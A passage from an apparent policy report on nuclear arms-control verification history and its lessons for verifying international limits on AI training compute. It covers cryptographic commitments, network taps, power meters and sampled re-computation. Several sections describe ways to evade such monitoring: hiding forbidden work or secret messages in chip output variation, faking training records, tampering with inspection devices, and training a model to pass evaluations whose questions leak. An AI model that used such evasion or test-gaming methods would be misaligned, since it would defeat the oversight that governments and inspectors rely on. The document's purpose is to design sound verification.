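The US government was less welcoming. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that when Soviet scientists came to help choose the matching sites in Nevada and California, American officials would not let them visit because the scientists did not represent their government. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that a US agency install 12 more stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, even though a Pentagon official was complaining that seismologists had "no hard data" from the country.

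The United States had also backed out of an earlier plan. In 1979 it proposed an American station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted. The United States then decided it could not supply the equipment because of export controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

A private group could move quickly because it committed neither government to anything. For the same reason, it could not settle the official dispute.

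### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. A crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast the cable gets shorter. A bigger explosion crushes it faster. The administration put the uncertainty in the estimated yield at a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. A one-metre error in the cable's position can change the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons.

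In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two countries decided to compare their measurement methods on real nuclear explosions. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow at the end of May 1988. On 17 August the United States exploded a bomb in Nevada, in a test called Kearsarge, while Soviet scientists took their own measurements on site. On 14 September the Soviet Union exploded a bomb at Semipalatinsk while American scientists took theirs.

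The Nevada result was awkward for Washington because two CORRTEX cables gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismometers, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department had already declared that the test was within the limit. It may well have been, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield as low as 125. But American officials had been unwilling to make the same kind of allowance for Soviet tests.

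Less is known about the Soviet explosion. Van der Vink and Paine write that the US government refused to release the yield, although the Soviet Union had given permission.

The negotiators wrote both methods into the treaty's new verification rules. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes ratification to the success of the experiments. Van der Vink and Paine, who are more sceptical, think the dispute lasted so long mainly because the Reagan and Bush administrations did not want to go on to a complete test ban. CORRTEX suited those administrations because it needs a cable in a drilled hole, which makes it useless against a secret test. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government regarded CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues".

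Both explanations are probably partly right. The experiment answered the official objection to the treaty. By 1990 the Bush administration had also said it would consider no further limits until the new rules had been working for an unspecified period, which made ratifying less risky for people who wanted to keep testing.

The scientists remembered the personal contact most. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the Soviet weapons scientist Evgeny Avrorin, who said the two sides "developed a level of trust in each other". Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought meeting American physicists had mattered more than the measurements. People who enjoyed working together may exaggerate how much it changed, and the centre calls the experiment a product of the thaw under Gorbachev. The scientists also describe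 trust in colleagues rather than in either government.

### A warhead on the *Slava*

The next experiment used good instruments but had much less effect. The Soviet Union wanted START to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. The United States, which was ahead in these missiles, argued that nobody could verify such a limit because the missiles are small and easy to hide. The US Navy also refused to let Soviet officials inspect its ships, and would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons.

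On 5 July 1989 the Soviet government let American scientists recruited by the NRDC onto the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta in the Black Sea. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) describes how they put a germanium detector on top of a missile launcher, directly over the warhead. Germanium detectors measure the energy of gamma rays precisely enough to show which materials emitted them. About ten minutes of data clearly revealed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. The same detector could probably have identified them from about 4 metres away.

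Soviet scientists tried to detect the warhead from further away. Their most successful instrument was a set of neutron counters on a helicopter, part of a Soviet Navy system that *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) calls "Sovietnik". It detected the warhead from as far as 76 metres, where it counted only about one neutron a second. Another Soviet team carried an array of gamma-ray counters past the cruiser on a landing ship and detected nothing.

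But the test was easy. The launcher stood above deck without any shielding, and the Soviet hosts had shown the Americans where the warhead was. A navy that wanted to cheat could keep warheads below deck, shield them or store them on shore. The experiment showed that inspectors could recognise a warhead they were standing next to, which hardly anyone had disputed, but it gave little evidence about whether they could find a hidden one.

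The experiment also left the question of secrecy open. Fetter and colleagues concluded that the readings revealed no sensitive design information, but they did learn that the warhead had almost no heavy metal around its uranium and that the Soviet Union must have reused uranium from its production reactors. A weapons designer might consider those details sensitive. Later projects, including trials by Britain and Norway, have tried to avoid the problem with information barriers.

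START, signed in 1991, did not cover sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised separately to declare how many they planned to deploy, with no inspections to check the numbers. Two months after the signing, President Bush unilaterally ordered the missiles removed from American ships.

### Twenty years of practice for the test ban

Scientists had much longer to prepare for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Console's *The GSE Story* recounts that experts meeting in Geneva in 1958 had already agreed that seismic waves were the only way to detect a deep underground explosion. In 1976, at Sweden's proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic data. The group met once or twice a year for the next twenty years, including the worst years of the early 1980s.

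The group first reviewed research, then tested parts of a working system. It ran its first technical test in 1984. In August 1986, a month after the first American station opened in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union proposed that countries exchange full seismic recordings as well as summary measurements. The group ran its second test in 1991. A third test, of a nearly complete global network, began full operation on 1 January 1995, according to Ringdal (1996).

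When negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they could adopt a network that scientists had already run. They also used it as the model for three others, which detect sound in the air, sound in the oceans, and radioactive material. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it. The stations operate even though the treaty has never come into force.

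The United States and China have a shorter history of joint technical work. Their nuclear weapons laboratories began an exchange programme in 1994, with narrower aims and less money than the equivalent American programme with Russia. The exchange with China ended later in the decade amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts that the Group of Scientific Experts shows technical testing can come before political agreement, but argues that two decades is too long for AI. He recommends short test cycles that the parties can keep revising, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or with each country running its own tests in parallel. The tests would measure what a system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on what kinds of cheating to test for,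 so that opponents cannot invent a new technical doubt whenever a deal is close. The yield dispute suggests that this danger is real, though a government that does not want a deal can also reject the test.

Some joint tests have started quickly. The NRDC's first station opened six weeks after the agreement, and the Nevada explosion took place 11 weeks after the foreign ministers signed. But in both cases the scientists used methods they had developed over many years. AI monitoring instruments are still under development. Joint tests could run alongside that work, so each side could also examine the equipment before the design was final.

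### Which AI research rivals could share

Officials have not got this far. The US-China talks in September 2026 were about notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, as Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported. Scientists have closer ties. American researchers on AI safety have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country since 2017, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

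Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of doing such research with a rival. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let the rival sabotage a shared system. They conclude that there is relatively little risk in researching verification methods or in agreeing on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Shared computing infrastructure is riskier because a partner could use it to build something harmful. Joint evaluations of dangerous capabilities are also riskier because they can involve secrets about biological or nuclear weapons.

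Verification research does well on this test because it mostly confirms claims the owner has already made. A method for proving how much training compute a developer used, for example, does not help anyone train a better model. The research still carries some risk, because designing a monitor that attaches to a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and inspectors in a data centre may notice how its security works. A rival could also hide a flaw in the jointly built equipment and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would probably work better for software than for chips, which are much harder to examine.

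The Carnegie Endowment (2026) instead thinks that one of the most valuable things the two countries could share is how they test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control. The two positions are compatible, because the most useful information to share may also be the riskiest. But verification research looks like the easier place to start, and any later treaty would need it.

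There is some Chinese interest in this work. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong calls for safety tests that third parties can repeat and for cryptographic evidence of what a model did. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They discuss how to turn broad safety goals into specific, checkable claims, and how the two countries could develop checking methods that both would trust. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies. The paper is a step towards joint experiments, but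 it does not report one.

### Trials of AI verification in 2026

The trials under way are much smaller than the Joint Verification Experiment, and none appears to involve American and Chinese teams working together. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two of them. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Devices on the network cables record the data going in and out, so that a verifier can later repeat some of the computations and check whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site on servers with Nvidia H100 chips, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures.

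Amodo gives no results for either trial, and it has a commercial interest in the field. Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, sketches a network monitor that both sides could trust, but does not try to solve the problem of undeclared chips.

Checking AI computations by repeating them raises a problem like the one in the yield dispute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that chips doing many low-precision calculations at once can produce slightly different outputs from the same model and input. A cheat could hide forbidden work or secret messages in those differences and blame the hardware. An honest country could also be falsely accused, as the Soviet Union was because of the rock at its test site. The two sides would need to know how much variation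 is normal on each other's chips before a dispute arose. The simplest way to find out would be to run the same computation in both countries, with both teams measuring it.

Such an experiment could start by calibrating the equipment on a training run whose size both sides knew. It would help only with claims that have an agreed unit. Training compute has one, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no counterpart to the physical measurements of nuclear verification for judging whether a system will do harm. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could also get in the way, as export controls did at Obninsk.

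The Nevada and Black Sea experiments also included no attempts to cheat, a gap that an AI experiment should try to fill. Each side could hide an extra computation in its own data centre to test whether the other's equipment could detect it. Governments might be reluctant to do this, since a host that succeeded would show its rival a way to evade the monitoring, and a host that knew a better method would have good reason to keep it secret.

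## What inspection reveals beyond compliance

A government can want an agreement, intend to keep it and still refuse inspectors because of what else they would see. In the talks that led to the 1963 test ban, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union accepted in principle that a ban on underground tests would need some inspections, since seismometers at the time could not always distinguish a small nuclear explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but underground tests stayed legal.

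The difference between three and seven visits was important. Suppose American seismometers recorded 50 unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who visited three of the 50 sites at random would have a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site. With seven visits, the chance would be 55 per cent.

Soviet negotiators had argued that compulsory inspections would collect information unrelated to testing, which they called espionage. A 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, cited in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, noted that access to Soviet territory might reveal new targets for an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Khrushchev also had a political reason to refuse more than three inspections. He told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues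 to accept three, believing that would satisfy Kennedy, and that he could not go back to them for more.

### A minimum and a maximum of transparency

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the transparency-security tradeoff is the main reason governments seldom limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive for both sides. They think fear of cheating is not enough to explain why limits are rare, because a government can always let the other side inspect. With enough access, inspectors would catch any cheating at once, whether or not the two governments trusted each other.

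Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each round the watching state either acts against its rival, for instance by attacking it or building up its own forces, or offers to divide whatever they are quarrelling over. The other state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it chooses whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs money and may fail, in which case the state can try again in the next round. Monitoring makes an attempt easier to detect but may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race.

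Secret arming does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one round, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the two states' combined gain from the deal, which is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what a newly armed state could get from a conflict, V is what a cheat gets if the other side catches it, and δ is the weight both states give to the next round. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. λ appears on the left because, in the model, everyone notices once a state has armed.

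The formula sets a minimum level of transparency, which is higher if a state can arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming. For example, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few extra weapons would change the balance of power less.

Transparency also has a maximum, because if inspectors learn too much, the watching state may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. A deal is safe only if what the watching state could get by attacking or arming, plus what the other could get by expelling the inspectors and arming, is no more than the deal is worth to both states combined. If the minimum transparency needed to assure one state of compliance is above the maximum that leaves the other safe, the two can reach a deal only if satellites and spies provide that minimum without inspectors.

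The prisoner's dilemma used earlier roughly illustrates this. Keeping the deal was worth 10, racing ahead unnoticed 14 and a mutual race 5, so secret cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection reached 44 per cent. Suppose that the value of openly breaking the deal rises steadily with the chance of detection, from 5 if a state's inspectors have learned nothing useful to 13 if they have seen everything. The state will then keep the deal as long as the chance of detection is between 44 and 62.5 per cent. If seeing everything would be worth 20, the maximum falls to 33 per cent, which is too low to deter secret cheating, so no agreement would hold.

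If inspections revealed only compliance, Coe and Vaynman's model would always allow a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. In this sense they agree with people who say that checking can replace trust. But the most inspection a state will accept still depends on trust, because the state has to believe that its rival will not exploit what the inspectors learn.

### Iraq, Britain's empty cupboard and the Cold War

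Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to visit his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes, and to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

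Coe and Vaynman think that, without the tradeoff, Iraq would have let the inspectors see everything and there would have been no war. They are probably right about why Saddam obstructed the inspectors, but it is less clear that full access would have satisfied Washington. Their evidence that inspectors could have settled the matter comes partly from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. An occupying army can go wherever it likes, so its search is a poor guide to what inspectors could have done in peacetime.

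Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Spies could watch a battleship during the years it took to build, but a factory could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers. Governments knew that inspection could work because Allied inspectors had successfully monitored German forces after 1918, but Britain refused to be inspected itself. The Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers worried about France as well as possible enemies, since Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack and the French might stop believing that promise if they learned of the shortages.

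Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA estimate that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. They find the same concern in nearly every later Cold War negotiation. The arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this does not show how much of it the tradeoff caused. They also rely largely on officials' statements to judge how severe the tradeoff was, and an official who dislikes a deal for other reasons can always object that it would expose secrets.

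### Where AI computing fits

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to identify which technologies make the tradeoff worst. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else inspectors will see. They classify 24 military technologies by these variables, and some classifications change over time.

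| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements that rely on satellites or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since the 1950s, satellites since 1970, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

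Missiles show why the first variable matters. In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected a US proposal to freeze missile numbers and allow inspections. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which included no inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe add that missiles had become easier to recognise. In 1962 Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and quite different from them.

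Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table a "dead zone". They put biotechnology there because weapons laboratories resemble civilian ones and inspectors would see the secrets of a large industry. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention. Satellites moved into the dead zone as they became more capable. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one.

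Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, and predict "insurmountable challenges" for attempts to control it. Their data do not test this, because the data exclude both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. Whether AI computing belongs in the dead zone also depends on the rule being verified. A ban on military training runs would be extremely hard to check, because chips training a model for an air force look like chips training a chatbot. Inspectors would not need to tell the two apart if a cap applied to all training runs above a certain size.

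Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar period, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and probably checked compliance from outside, but at enormous economic cost. A cap on the largest training runs would cost much less, though it would still sacrifice some civilian benefits. Military and civilian uses would also remain integrated, since the same data centre may serve an army, a bank and millions of ordinary users. Under such a cap, AI computing would be closer to warships and aircraft than to biotechnology, and an agreement would depend on how well the parties could restrict what inspectors see.

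### Inspectors at the factory gate

American negotiators of the INF Treaty at first wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere", but backed away when it seemed Moscow might agree. Coe and Vaynman recount that critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. More seriously, they could have asked to see American stealth technology and advanced radars. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

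The final treaty restricted short-notice inspections to listed sites and let each country keep inspectors permanently at the gates of one missile plant in the other. The American post was at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Because the two missiles had identical first stages, American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister and showed the inspectors little else. The inspectors could check what left the plant without seeing how it was made. Even so, Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

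Inspections under the INF Treaty ended after 13 years, as the treaty provided, which limited what each side could learn. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile after the inspections had ended, and left the treaty in 2019.

Moscow accepted inspectors partly because of clever procedures, but also because its political leaders thought that exposure would embarrass the army without changing the balance of power. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions there. The political leaders overruled him. They might have worried more about exposure if they had expected an attack. Coe and Vaynman explain whether a deal happens by the severity of the tradeoff, but here that severity seems to have depended partly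 on how dangerous Soviet leaders thought the United States was.

### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, had to protect private companies' secrets as well as military ones. US officials had argued for years about how much access inspectors should have. In 1984 the office of the Secretary of Defense wanted them to have "unimpeded" access to every military or government-owned site. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose access it could not accept itself. Chemical companies also pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

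The convention addressed this through managed access. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse outright, but it can negotiate what the inspectors see once they arrive. It may put away documents, cover equipment, log off computers and offer access to a random selection of rooms that the inspectors choose. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking for banned or controlled chemicals, so that the inspectors do not learn what else the plant makes. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withheld is unrelated to chemical weapons.

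Inspectors have used milder versions of these methods on thousands of routine visits. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how effective managed access is against a host that is hiding a weapon.

### The device that Britain and Norway built

Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect because the warhead itself is secret. In 2007 Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier that could confirm what was inside a sealed container without revealing anything more. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the prototype. A germanium detector measured gamma rays from the container, and an electronic unit compared the readings with the radioactive material the host had declared. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant there was too little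 or none. The unit then deleted the data.

Britain and Norway practised an inspection in Norway in June 2009, using a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain played the inspector, so that Norway would not learn anything about real weapons. The hosts made the inspectors hand over phones and watches, change clothes and write in numbered notepads, which the hosts read afterwards. The hosts also supplied all the equipment used in the secure area and took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

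These precautions reassured the host but gave the inspectors reason to worry about tampering. A host will want to take the device apart before use to check that it won't record secret information, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) points out that this is an ideal opportunity to alter it. An altered device could show a green light whatever was in the container. Under New START, an inspecting country that brought its own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling the equipment with an inspector present, and stored it between inspections.

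Britain and Norway tried to address both fears by designing the device together from cheap commercial parts. The inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then take the original away to examine, so a host that tampered with a module risked discovery. After a measurement, however, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data and controlled which light came on, presumably because it might still contain secrets.

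A second exercise, at a British nuclear weapons site in 2010, put more emphasis on the host's security. Norway now played the inspector. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts would not provide building plans or explain how the warhead container was made. Because of this secrecy, the visit proved very little: the inspectors could not tell whether someone might remove material by another route or "spoof" the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection plan.

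By 2015, after eight years of work by Britain and Norway, allies with no reason to cheat each other, the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. In *NWS and NNWS*, a talk by one of the Norwegian scientists, Høibråten (2011) said that an information barrier is "only as good as the level of trust placed in it". The talk also left open how inspectors could know that the first object the host showed them was a real warhead.

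A different approach is to avoid collecting the secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes an instrument that counts neutrons at a few chosen energies and never records a full spectrum. The inspectors would then have no sensitive digital recording to hide and no digital processor to authenticate.

### What a data centre would give away

A complete count of a country's chips would tell a rival the most computing power it could devote to its military or anything else, even though counting seems the least intrusive way to inspect a data centre. Harack and colleagues point out that a military that depends on its chips will not want a rival to know where they all are, and that their locations would also help someone plan a cyberattack. In China, a count could show how well American export controls were working and how many good chips Chinese factories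 could make. Beijing might want to hide a shortage for the same reason the Admiralty did.

Power readings would show roughly what the chips were doing. Training tends to keep chips busy for weeks at a time, while demand from users rises and falls over the day. Suppose a meter shows a steady 70 megawatts for 90 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, about 50,000 chips are running. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total over the 90 days is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which an inspector could compare with the declared training compute.

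A competitor who saw minute-by-minute readings of a data centre's power use would learn when a company had started training its next model, how often the run had failed and when it finished, perhaps months before any announcement. If the data centre also served the military, a rival could take a sudden jump in power use during a crisis as a warning that something was about to happen.

Network traffic would probably reveal the most. Encryption hides the content of messages but usually not their size or destination, so an inspector could estimate how many customers a company had and notice a steady flow of data to a military base. The pattern of traffic between chips could show how engineers had divided a model across the chips, which is a valuable trade secret. An inspector who could read the contents of the traffic might be able to copy the model.

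Inspectors could accept less detail, such as monthly electricity use instead of readings every minute. This would protect most of these secrets but make it easier to disguise a forbidden run as ordinary business. Harack and colleagues note that it is very difficult to tell what kind of work chips are doing from data on their use, even when there is a lot of data and no one is trying to hide the work. Inspectors would therefore have reason to ask for more access, unless engineers can build monitors that check a computation without exposing it.

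### How distrust raises the price of access

In Coe and Vaynman's model, each state knows what the other wants. Real governments have to guess, and distrust makes both sides of the tradeoff worse because governments ask to see more when they suspect a rival of cheating and are willing to show less when they suspect it of spying or planning an attack.

Fear that the other side will exploit what its inspectors see can prevent an agreement even when both governments intend to keep it. Suppose each government would gain 5 from a deal but lose 20 if the other exploited what it learned. If each thinks the chance of this is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 2 and the deal is worth having. If each thinks it is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 6 and both refuse, even if neither plans to exploit anything.

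A government's refusal of an inspection may be only weak evidence that it is cheating, because honest governments also have secrets to protect. Suppose half of all honest governments would refuse a particular inspection to protect unrelated secrets, and 90 per cent of cheats would refuse it. A government that was 20 per cent sure its rival was cheating should be only 31 per cent sure after a refusal. American officials made a much stronger inference about Iraq because they did not realise how much an Iraqi government without banned weapons would still have wanted to hide. If China refused to let American inspectors count the chips in a data centre, it might be hiding a training run or the fact that it had fewer chips than Washington thought.

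## How AI computing could be monitored

A government checking a rival's compliance with a limit on AI training would have to confirm that the rival used its declared computing as stated and that it had no large amount of undeclared computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits each of these tasks in two. For declared computing, a verifier first checks that the declaration is accurate, then that the declared work followed the rules. The second check is needed because a company might truthfully declare a model that it had never put through a required safety test. For undeclared computing, the verifier looks for extra work inside known data centres, and for undeclared data centres or large collections of chips.

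A violator has to get past only one of these four checks and will choose the weakest. If three of them would each catch a violation 95 per cent of the time and the other only 20 per cent of the time, a careful violator has about a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Better meters in declared data centres would then barely raise that chance, because the violator would work somewhere else.

### Six layers

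Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American think tank RAND, group the available methods into six "layers". A complete layer could in principle do all four checks by itself, so using several would give some protection if one failed. The layers cover only large-scale computing, meaning work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
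|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Existing features are probably too easy to break |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, which analysts compare with the declared work | The analysis still has unsolved technical problems |
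| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. The chip layer has the hardest problem, because nobody can repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and meters, which most experiments so far have used, can be added to chips that companies already own.

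The layers are less independent than they appear in the table. Someone has to analyse the data from both taps and sensors in a facility that both governments trust, so a flaw in that facility would weaken both layers.

### One declared training run

Suppose a Chinese company declares the run from the earlier power-reading example, in which 50,000 chips work for 90 days and perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total. American verifiers want to confirm the declaration without seeing the model. Assume for now that both sides trust the equipment.

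The verifiers begin by counting the chips, recording their serial numbers and installing cameras so that no chips can arrive or leave unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this requires access but no new technology.

The company then makes cryptographic commitments to its training code and data. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string or find a second file that produces the same one. The company gives the verifiers the strings and keeps the files. During training, it also saves a snapshot of the partly trained model about every 13 minutes and gives the verifiers a string for each one. By the end of the run, the verifiers have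 about 10,000 strings, which reveal nothing about the model, and the company can't later substitute different code, data or snapshots without producing strings that don't match.

The story could still be false, so attached devices collect separate evidence of what the chips did. A power meter shows roughly how hard they worked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway on every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world, which would hash all the traffic in both directions. The verifiers would receive only the hashes, and the company would store the traffic in case the verifiers asked about it later. The design is meant to work for data centres with 100,000 chips or more. It would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building without leaving a record, though it would not directly stop the work.

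Next, the verifiers choose some segments of the run at random. For each one, the company takes the opening snapshot, the code and the relevant data to a separate data centre that both governments guard. A computer there hashes the files to check that they match the earlier commitments. It then repeats that segment of the training and compares the result with the next snapshot, allowing for the small differences that chips normally produce.

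The same facility can test the finished model, for instance for knowledge of biological weapons. The verifiers would also want to keep their questions secret, because the questions might themselves contain dangerous knowledge and a company that knew them in advance could train its model to pass (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*). Afterward, only the results leave the building, perhaps just a yes or no.

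Finally, the verifiers add up the declared work and compare it with the most the chips could have done in 90 days. If the two totals are close, the chips had too little time left for another large run.

### How much checking is enough

Repeating the whole run would be as expensive as the original, but a sample is usually enough. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifiers check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

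1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of segments are false, 60 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. This chance hardly depends on the total number of segments. In the example, 60 checks would repeat 0.6 per cent of the run, and 300 chips could do that in 90 days.

Small violations take more computing to detect. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, if 0.1 per cent of records were false, it would take 3,200 checks to detect this with 96 per cent confidence. Those checks would require nearly a third as much computing as the example run itself. Saving snapshots ten times as often would shorten each segment and reduce this to about 3 per cent, but the company would have to store ten times as many copies of its model.

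Sampling also assumes that a false segment will fail the check. A company may be able to prepare records of work it never did that would still pass a partial repeat, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such records as an unsolved research problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates methods of proving how a model was trained as needing more research and development.

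The final addition is less exact than the sampling. Every operation uses energy, so a data centre's total energy use limits how much computing it could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives this limit from power readings but calls it an open question how tightly sensors can constrain a dishonest operator. If verifiers can account for a data centre's work to within 5 per cent, then in one large enough for 10²⁷ operations, up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations could be unexplained.

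The effect of such an error depends on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a set size. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. An error of 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be harmless under a limit of 10²⁷, but under a limit of 10²⁴ it could hide 50 forbidden training runs.

### What experiments have found

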